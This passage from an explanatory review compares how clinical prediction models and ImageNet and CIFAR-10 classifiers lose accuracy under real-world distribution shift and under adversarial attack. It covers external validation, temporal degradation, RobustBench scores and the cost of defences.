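|---|---|---|
| Adults in intensive care; China, US and Netherlands | 0.86 | 0.86, and 0.84 in a prospective test |
| Adults in intensive care; Taiwan | 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.87 at four sites |
| Adults in hospital; several centres in China | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.81 at five sites |
| Adults in hospital; one large Chinese hospital | 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
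| Adults in intensive care; US | 0.88 | 0.84 in a later period, 0.82 in other places |
| Adults in intensive care; China and US | 0.72 | 0.58 in a US database, 0.80 at a Chinese hospital |
| Children in hospital; China | 0.85 | 0.87 |

*Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviews models for intensive care. One model's score fell from 0.85 to 0.76 and another's from 0.88 to 0.78, while a third's fell only from 0.90 to 0.89 and a fourth's rose from 0.94 to 0.95.

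Seventeen studies from the two reviews report both scores. The median loss is about 0.05 when each study's outside results are averaged. Seven of the models lost between 0.05 and 0.10, two lost more, five lost less than 0.05 and three gained slightly. Averaging within a study hides some of the instability. The model in the sixth row of the table lost only 0.03 on average, because a rise at one site partly cancelled out a severe fall at the other.

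These figures measure the fall from the developer's internal score, so they include any difference in how hard the patients were to predict.

### Why some reviews find no loss

Other reviews report almost no difference between internal and external scores, or higher external scores. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.839 in internal tests and 0.830 in external ones. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (Bu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which covers a chronic inflammation of the bowel, reports 0.83 internally and 0.87 externally.

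In both comparisons, the internal and external averages come from different sets of models, so the averages can differ for that reason. Li and colleagues averaged 81 models for the internal figure and only 13 for the external one. In the colitis review, the external average comes from four studies, and only two of the 30 studies reported both scores with margins of error.

Suppose researchers build ten models. Six have an internal AUROC of 0.75 and nobody tests them elsewhere. The other four have an internal AUROC of 0.90, and all four fall to 0.84 at a new hospital. The internal average is 0.81 and the external average is 0.84, so performance seems to improve by 0.03 although every model that moved got worse. In general,

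difference between the averages = change in the models that moved + head start of the models that moved

In the example, the change is −0.06 and the head start is 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09, which add up to +0.03. Readers can't separate the change from the head start if a review publishes only the two averages.

The measured fall also depends on what counts as "external". Three of the eight external tests in the diabetic kidney review used later patients from the same source as the training data, and a fourth drew its training and test data from one large database. These tests are useful, but moving to an unrelated hospital would be harder.

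Bu and colleagues were surprised by this result and offer several explanations. The four studies with external scores predicted outcomes that may be easier to foresee, such as short-term response to a drug. Teams whose models failed elsewhere may not have published. With only four studies, the average is also uncertain. When they removed one small study that had inflated the internal average, that average fell from 0.83 to 0.78, which made the apparent improvement on external data larger.

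Unpaired reviews of medical-imaging models show similarly small gaps between internal and external results. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.93 for 15 studies with internal tests and 0.90 for eight with external tests. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of software that detects macular degeneration from photographs of the retina, reports a pooled sensitivity of 91% for studies with external validation and 90% for those without. Such results show that good scores on outside data are common, but they are weak evidence that any particular model will keep its score when used somewhere new.

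### Schizophrenia models that fell to chance

The worst failure in a careful comparison comes from psychiatry. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Adam Chekroud and colleagues, 2024) used data from five international trials to train and test models that predict which patients with schizophrenia will improve on antipsychotic drugs. The models predicted well in the trial they were trained on, but no better than chance in the others.

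More varied training data did not solve the problem. A model trained on four trials together still predicted no better than chance on the fifth. In the satellite benchmarks, by contrast, adding places and years to the training data had recovered much of the loss.

One possible reason is that the patients' records held little information about who would respond to a drug. A model could then do well within one trial by learning patterns peculiar to its patients, clinics or procedures, but those patterns would not help it elsewhere. A kidney-injury model has more reliable information to use, because blood tests reflect the state of the kidneys in any hospital. The schizophrenia result is a warning about predictions of treatment response in particular, and the loss is far larger than is normal for models of heart disease or X-rays.

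### Which way the biases push

Several biases make published losses larger than the loss caused by moving a model to a new place. The most common is an inflated starting score. A model with many adjustable weights, trained on few patients, can fit chance patterns in its sample. If a developer tries ten models and reports the best one, luck also raises the reported score. Neither gain carries over to new patients, even in the same hospital. One kidney-injury model in the review by Bakhit and colleagues had an internal AUROC of 0.993 and no external test, and the reviewers suspected overfitting.

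Weak methods are common. Shi and colleagues judged 44 of the 47 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias. *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021) found that models with a high risk of bias were worse at ranking patients.

Reviews also include tests on patients the model was poorly matched to. Of the cardiovascular tests that Wessler and colleagues classified, 42% used patients who only distantly resembled those the model was developed on. A hospital that checked whether a model suited its patients would avoid some of the losses seen in such tests.

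Other biases hide losses. Teams may leave disappointing results unpublished, and Patel and colleagues note that their review excluded papers that did not report an AUROC, which could have removed unfavourable results. In the cardiovascular review, the change in performance was 9.8 percentage points better when a model's developers tested it on outside data in the article that introduced it than when unconnected researchers did, a difference almost as large as the median loss of 11%.

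External data can also be too easy. Pearson reports in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* that one set of breast ultrasound images in the radiology review contained very straightforward cases. Yu and colleagues advise caution when a model scores higher on external data than on internal data, because the external images may be unrepresentative or overlap with the training data.

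The largest gap in the evidence is the models that nobody has tested elsewhere.

| Review | Models or studies | Without an outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Wessler and colleagues, heart disease | 1,382 models | 58% |
| Shi and colleagues, kidney injury in intensive care | 47 studies | 70% |
| Li and colleagues, diabetic kidney disease | 26 studies | 69% |

Most studies in other fields also lack external tests. *Radiology artificial intelligence* found external validation in 77 of 535 studies published from 2015 to 2019. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models that predict infections and other complications after abdominal surgery. Only 15 had tested the main model on later patients, at another centre or through independent researchers, and none had measured whether using a model improved patients' outcomes.

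Untested models would probably lose more than tested ones. The tested cardiovascular models were developed on larger samples (a median of 2,130 patients, against 1,227 for the untested ones), though both groups had almost the same original AUROCs. Overfitting is more likely to inflate the score of a model developed on a smaller sample.

Gulati and colleagues chose the models and ran every test themselves, so no failure could go unpublished, which makes their experiment a partial check on the findings above. After allowing for the narrow range of patients in the trials, the typical loss from wrong predictions was roughly 0.04 to 0.06, close to the losses in radiology and kidney injury. For models of heart attack and unstable angina, almost the whole fall, from 0.76 to 0.70, came from the narrower range of patients. The check is limited because the trials had recorded the necessary information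 for only 104 of 674 candidate models.

### Whether 91% of models get worse with time

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, report that performance deteriorated over time in 91% of the 128 cases they examined. Each case paired one of four standard methods with one of 32 datasets. They did not study any AI products, so the 91% is not a failure rate for products.

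The datasets covered flight delays at 15 American airports, the share prices of 11 companies, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. The methods were a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. All of them predicted a quantity, such as the next day's share price, rather than making a diagnosis or reading an image.

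In each simulation, the researchers trained a model on one year of data and tested it after a randomly chosen delay, without retraining it. They then compared its mean squared error (MSE) after a delay of d days with its error at the time of training, t:

relative error = MSE(t + d) / MSE(t)

A value of 1 means no change, and a value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. The paper does not state how large or how lasting a rise had to be to count among the 91%, so that figure could include small rises as well as large ones. The models started with an R², the share of variation they explained, of 0.7 to 0.9. If the quantity being predicted stays equally variable, a 10% rise in squared error lowers an R² of 0.80 to 0.78, which few users would notice, while a doubling lowers it to 0.60.

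The 128 cases are also far from independent, because each dataset appears four times, airports have weather and airlines in common, and share prices move together. Flights and share prices make up 26 of the 32 datasets, so the percentage mostly describes those two subjects. Share prices are a hard test for some of the methods. An ordinary random forest, for example, cannot predict a value above the highest in its training data, so its error must eventually grow if a price keeps rising.

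Vela and colleagues picked datasets without abrupt changes, but many models still got worse, some suddenly after a year or more of good results. The choice of method mattered a great deal. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year while the linear regression stayed accurate. Some models of patient waiting times and weather kept virtually the same accuracy for several years.

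The researchers did not train a fresh model for each later period, so part of the rise in error may reflect days that were harder for any model to predict. The result is a good reason to retest a model as it ages, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how likely its own model is to fail. The German hospital models that kept their AUROCs through the pandemic are a closer comparison for that.

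## Real-world shift and adversarial attack compared

Researchers who study attacks look for adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a model err. A photograph altered this way usually looks the same to a person, but such changes can take an undefended image classifier from mostly right to always wrong. In the earlier cases, by contrast, nobody changed the scanners, patients or record systems in order to make a model fail.

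### Average error and worst-case error

A test on new data and a test under attack measure different kinds of error. Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its correct label, with 1(…) equal to 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, as before. After a distribution shift, the error is an average over images from the new place or time:

error after shift = E_new[1(f(x) ≠ y)]

Under attack, the images come from the original source, and the model fails on an image if any permitted change δ makes it wrong:

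error under attack = E_old[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1(f(x + δ) ≠ y)]

The expression ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single colour value in the image, and ε is the limit on that change. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255. The standard limit for ImageNet classifiers is 4, so no value can change by more than about 1.6% of the range.

A model's error rate under attack reflects the worst permitted change to each image, so it can be far higher than the average over all permitted changes. Suppose that for every image, one in a million permitted changes fools a model. If the changes happened at random, the model would make about one extra error per million images. An attacker who found such a change for every image would raise the error rate to 100%. A hospital therefore cannot infer from a model's zero accuracy under attack how often ordinary variation will cause errors.

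Natural changes can also be much larger than the limit set for adversarial ones. A new stain or camera can alter almost every pixel by far more than 4 steps out of 255, so a model that withstands every attack within that limit could still fail at another hospital.

### New photographs for ImageNet classifiers

Researchers have measured how much accuracy classifiers trained on ImageNet lose under both real-world shift and adversarial attack, which allows a direct comparison. These classifiers choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

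In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the steps used to create the original ImageNet test set. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. Every classifier did worse on the new set, called ImageNetV2, usually by 10 to 14 percentage points.

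| Classifier | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance cannot explain drops this large, since the margin of error on 10,000 photographs is about one point. Repeated tuning on the original test set is also an unlikely explanation. Developers had tuned their models on it for almost a decade, but if that had inflated the scores, the newer models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have lost the most. Instead they lost the least, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

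Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder to classify. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the classifiers recovered almost exactly their original accuracy. The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't measure the effect of shift alone.

ObjectNet is a harsher test that shows objects in unusual poses or from unusual viewpoints, as Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. Andrei Barbu and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2019 that classifiers did 40 to 45 percentage points worse on it than on ImageNet. People can still easily recognise a chair lying on its side, so harder images are a less convincing explanation for this drop.

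### Accuracy under attack, with and without a defence

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Most use adversarial training, in which developers alter training images to cause errors and teach the network to classify them correctly. The table gives results from spring 2026 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories.

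| Classifier | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 without a defence | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with a defence (the better of the two from before 2021 with the highest scores) | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, best defended network | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, network without a defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best defended network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The CIFAR-10 tests allow changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, twice the ImageNet limit. Defences have improved since 2021, when *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* put the leading CIFAR-10 scores at around 60% of the undefended network's ordinary accuracy. The best score is now 78% of that accuracy.

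A score under attack is an upper limit, because a stronger attack may find errors that AutoAttack missed. The CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench shows several such corrections. A defence called MeanSparse first scored 75.3%, which would have put it in first place, but a stronger attack cut this to 73.1%. Another defended network dropped from 71.3% to 64.2%. Scores on new hospital data can also change, but testers there don't search for the inputs that would lower them most.

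Defended networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 defended ImageNet classifiers with undefended ones of the same design. The defended ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average, with results ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better. On CIFAR-10, the 41 defended networks that had an exact undefended match were 7.9 points less accurate on average.

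Part of these gaps may come from differences in training, since Bunzel took the undefended scores from published papers and public model collections. The gap is larger for buyers who could choose a different design. The best undefended ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's data is 91.0% accurate, 12.4 points above the best defended one. None of the defended models in the comparison is newer than 2024, so it is uncertain how much accuracy current designs lose when defended.

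### Losses on one scale

A fall of ten points means more for a model that starts near guessing than for one that starts far above it. The losses are easier to compare as a share of the performance above guessing:

share lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

| Case | Before | After | Guessing | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional X-ray network, NIH to Stanford | AUROC 0.857 | 0.824 | 0.5 | 9% |
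| ResNet-152, original ImageNet test to ImageNetV2 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Best defended ImageNet network, under attack | 78.6% | 59.7% | 0.1% | 24% |
| Best defended CIFAR-10 network, under attack | 93.7% | 73.7% | 10% | 24% |
| Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, Epic's figures to Michigan | AUROC 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 50% to 61% |
| Tumour detection in Camelyon17, known hospitals to a new one | 93.2% | 70.3% | 50% | 53% |
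| Undefended ImageNet network, under attack | 76.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Undefended CIFAR-10 network, under attack | 94.8% | 0.0% | 10% | 112% |

Attacks on undefended networks cause the largest losses in the table, but a network with a good defence loses less under attack than the tumour network did without being attacked. Heart-disease models had a median loss of 11% in outside tests, close to the ImageNetV2 result.

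A share above 100% means that the model does worse than guessing. Natural shift seldom causes this, because a model that has lost all useful information is still right as often as a guess. The schizophrenia models fell to chance when researchers applied them to new trials. The clearest case of a result below chance was the comparison of tissue patches, but researchers had arranged for the institution to point to the wrong answer, which made the test close to an attack.

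The highest possible share depends on the number of categories. If an attack made the tumour network wrong on every patch, its loss would be 93.2/43.2, or 216%, while the loss for a classifier with 1,000 categories can barely exceed 100%. The difference between the last two rows of the table is therefore not evidence that the CIFAR-10 attack was more severe.

Mixing accuracy with AUROC causes a more serious problem, because accuracy depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. The children's pneumonia model from Guangzhou lost 49% of its above-chance AUROC in Vietnam (0.976 to 0.742). But at its original threshold it flagged no child who had pneumonia, so its balanced accuracy was at most 50%, a loss of all its above-chance performance by that measure. The 9% figure for the X-ray network likewise doesn't reflect that, at its original threshold, the network caught only one of 121 edema cases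 at Stanford.

The rows also have different starting points. The sepsis figure starts from the developer's own score, which used different labels and timing, so it probably overstates the effect of moving the model to Michigan. The loss from an attack depends on how much researchers let it change the picture. If they allowed no change, the loss would be zero, and if they allowed enough, an attack could defeat any classifier by replacing the picture. The table is good for a rough comparison, but a gap of a few percentage points between rows means little.

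### Whether defences against attack help with natural shift

More accurate classifiers usually do better on new data too, so a high score after a shift does not prove that a model copes well with change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore look at effective robustness, which compares a model with ordinary models of the same original accuracy:

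effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − β(original accuracy)

Here β gives the accuracy that ordinary models with a given original score reach after the shift. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results that can serve as β for ImageNetV2:

β(a) = 1.11 × a − 20.2, with a in percent

ResNet-152 scored 67.0% on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts 66.7%, so its effective robustness was 0.3 points. PNASNet beat ResNet-152 on the new photographs by more than five points, but its effective robustness was 0.4 points. It did better because it was already more accurate on the original ImageNet test set.

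The measure works only if the two scores are reliably linked. Miller and colleagues' *Accuracy on the Line* and later studies found such a link for many shifts. The Camelyon17 hospitals were an exception, because scores at the new hospital varied so widely that a network's distance from the line may reflect little more than its random seed.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise, simulated weather and adversarial attacks, and others were natural differences between collections of photographs. Models that resisted the artificial changes often were little or no better than other models at resisting the natural ones. Most techniques designed to make models robust did not help with natural shift. Training on larger and more varied data helped in several cases, as it had in the satellite benchmarks, but most of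 the accuracy loss remained.

If a defence lowers ordinary accuracy and adds no effective robustness, it also lowers accuracy on new data. The undefended ResNet-50 in the earlier table is 76.5% accurate on ImageNet, and the trend line predicts 64.7% on ImageNetV2. The defended one is 64.0% accurate on ImageNet, with a predicted 50.9% on ImageNetV2. The defence therefore lowers accuracy by 12.5 points on the original test and would lower it by about 14 points on new photographs. The ImageNetV2 figures are estimates from the trend, not measured results for these two networks.

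Even among artificial changes, defences against adversarial attack help with some and not others. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy simulated fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three defended networks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Those defences were designed for tiny changes to each pixel and evidently do not prepare a network for the loss of contrast in fog.

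Adversarial training helps on average across all the simulated changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, including noise and blur. One network trained to resist the same kind of attack scored 82.8%, compared with 73.5% for the undefended network. The defended network was also larger and had extra training data, so the defence may not account for the whole gain. Networks trained specifically for such changes reached 92.8%.

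In the ImageNet results, the model that lost less accuracy still ended up less accurate. Under the same kinds of simulated change, an undefended ResNet-50 fell by 37 points to 39.5%, while a larger defended network fell by 33 points to 36.1%. The defended network had started eight points lower.

### Whether brittle features cause both losses

In an influential 2019 paper, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial attacks work because networks use features that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. In one experiment, they slightly altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained on these photographs still classified many unaltered ones correctly. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that carry real information about the categories, even though people do not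 notice them.

This resembles how the chest X-ray networks learned to recognise hospitals. On this view, attacks and natural shift expose the same weakness: models can perform well on familiar data by relying on features that fail when conditions change.

How easily a feature can be attacked doesn't determine whether it is stable between hospitals. A faint texture in tumour tissue might mean the same thing everywhere, even though a small change to the image could erase it. The metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray is too large and bright to be hidden by changing pixel values by 4 steps out of 255, yet it stops predicting pneumonia at another hospital. A defence that discourages a network from using faint textures could even make it rely more on the token.

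Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when this happens in a simplified setting. A common example is a classifier that separates water birds from land birds, trained mostly on photographs that show each kind against its usual background. The classifier can use the bird, which always matches the label, or the background, which usually does. Let m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the bird and the background separate the two classes, and let τ be the weight the classifier gives to the background relative to the bird. Then

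accuracy = Φ((m₁ ± τ × m₂) / √(m₁ + τ² × m₂))

The plus sign applies to birds on their usual background and the minus sign to birds on the other background. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z.

Suppose m₁ and m₂ are both 4 and 95% of the training photographs show the usual background.

| Weight on the background | Usual background | Other background | Training mix | Equal mix |
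|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| τ = 0.5 | 99.6% | 81.4% | 98.7% | 90.5% |

A model that uses the background gains one point of accuracy on photographs like its training data and loses seven on photographs where the backgrounds are evenly mixed. Whether a defence against adversarial attack helps with this shift depends on whether it raises or lowers τ.

Earlier theory had found that adversarial training, which trains a model on altered data, often increases the model's reliance on cues such as the background behind a bird. Wang and colleagues found that it can also reduce this reliance. When they limited the largest change to any one value, adversarial training reduced the use of the background if the link between background and label was only moderately strong. If the link was very strong, it did so only when the bird was easy enough to recognise compared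 with the background.

Their evidence comes from formulas and artificial data, so it may not carry over to real images. If it does, the pooled chest X-rays would be a bad case for such a defence, because the hospital an X-ray came from strongly predicted pneumonia and was much easier to recognise than pneumonia itself.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that defended networks resemble human vision only to a limited extent. Supporters of the single-weakness view can still point to signs of resemblance in experiments the paper cites, where images designed to steer a defended network also changed what people reported seeing and how neurons in monkeys' brains responded.

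One study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two defended ImageNet classifiers disagreed. For example, one might call a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched a person's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of other people matched it about 86% of the time.

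The four classifiers were bound to average about 50%, because on every picture one of the two being compared had to match the person's choice and the other had to be wrong. The more informative result is that none of the four stood out. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other defended classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because the pictures were meant to divide classifiers of this kind, but resisting attacks clearly did not make the networks categorize pictures as people do.

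Natural shifts may not all share a single weakness, but Jeon and colleagues found that a method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others. They trained more than 100,000 models with 26 methods on shifts that included shortcuts, rare groups and groups missing from the training data. Simple random alterations of the training images worked best overall, ahead of more elaborate methods, including two that add adversarial noise.

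By contrast, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, found that the ranking of more than 40 classifiers changed with the type and severity of the shift. They generated pictures with 14 gradual changes of weather or artistic style, such as increasing snow. Both findings can be true, because a training method can help with most shifts even if one classifier beats another in snow but loses to it on drawings. Neither study shows that resisting attacks would help a model at a new hospital.

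### Systems that nobody is attacking

Attack results may matter even to hospitals, most of which have no reason to think that someone is altering their X-rays. Croce and colleagues list uses for defended networks beyond security, citing work suggesting that these networks can be a better starting point for new tasks, make decisions that are easier to interpret, and resist some changes they did not meet in training.

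Attack results also give reason for caution about test scores. A network that is 76.5% accurate on ordinary photographs and 0% accurate on nearly identical ones altered by an attack has not learned the categories in the way one might assume from the first score. This is a good reason to test a model on outside data before relying on it, although the attack result cannot be used to predict how that test will turn out. A system that nobody attacks today may also attract attackers once money depends on its output.

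The main argument on the other side is the cost. If nobody attacks, a defended network simply makes more mistakes. The two ResNet-50 networks show how common attacks would have to be before the defence paid for itself. If q is the share of images that someone has attacked, the networks are equally accurate when

76.5 × (1 − q) = 64.0 × (1 − q) + 35.0 × q

This gives q = 12.5/47.5, or 26%, so the defended network would make fewer errors only if more than 26% of all images were attacks. For the best defended ImageNet network, the threshold would be about 12% if its defence lowered ordinary accuracy by the average 8.5 points.

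The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. An attacker would choose the errors that benefit them most, such as getting a forbidden image past a filter, so a defence can be worthwhile at much lower rates of attack. This doesn't apply to a hospital with no attackers, where a model is more likely to lose accuracy because of a new scanner or a different mix of patients. The evidence that attack defences help with those changes is weak.

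Developers can borrow the idea of searching for a breaking point without imagining an attacker. Dünkel and colleagues increase one realistic change, such as snow, until a classifier first gets a picture wrong:

failure point = the smallest severity s at which f(x_s) ≠ y

An adversarial attack searches through every small change to an image's pixels, including many that no camera would produce. A test of real-world shift instead makes a single change that could happen outdoors, such as snow, increasingly severe until the classifier fails. A developer can use the failure point to see how much snow the classifier tolerates, which matters more to a driver on an ordinary winter road than its score under attack.
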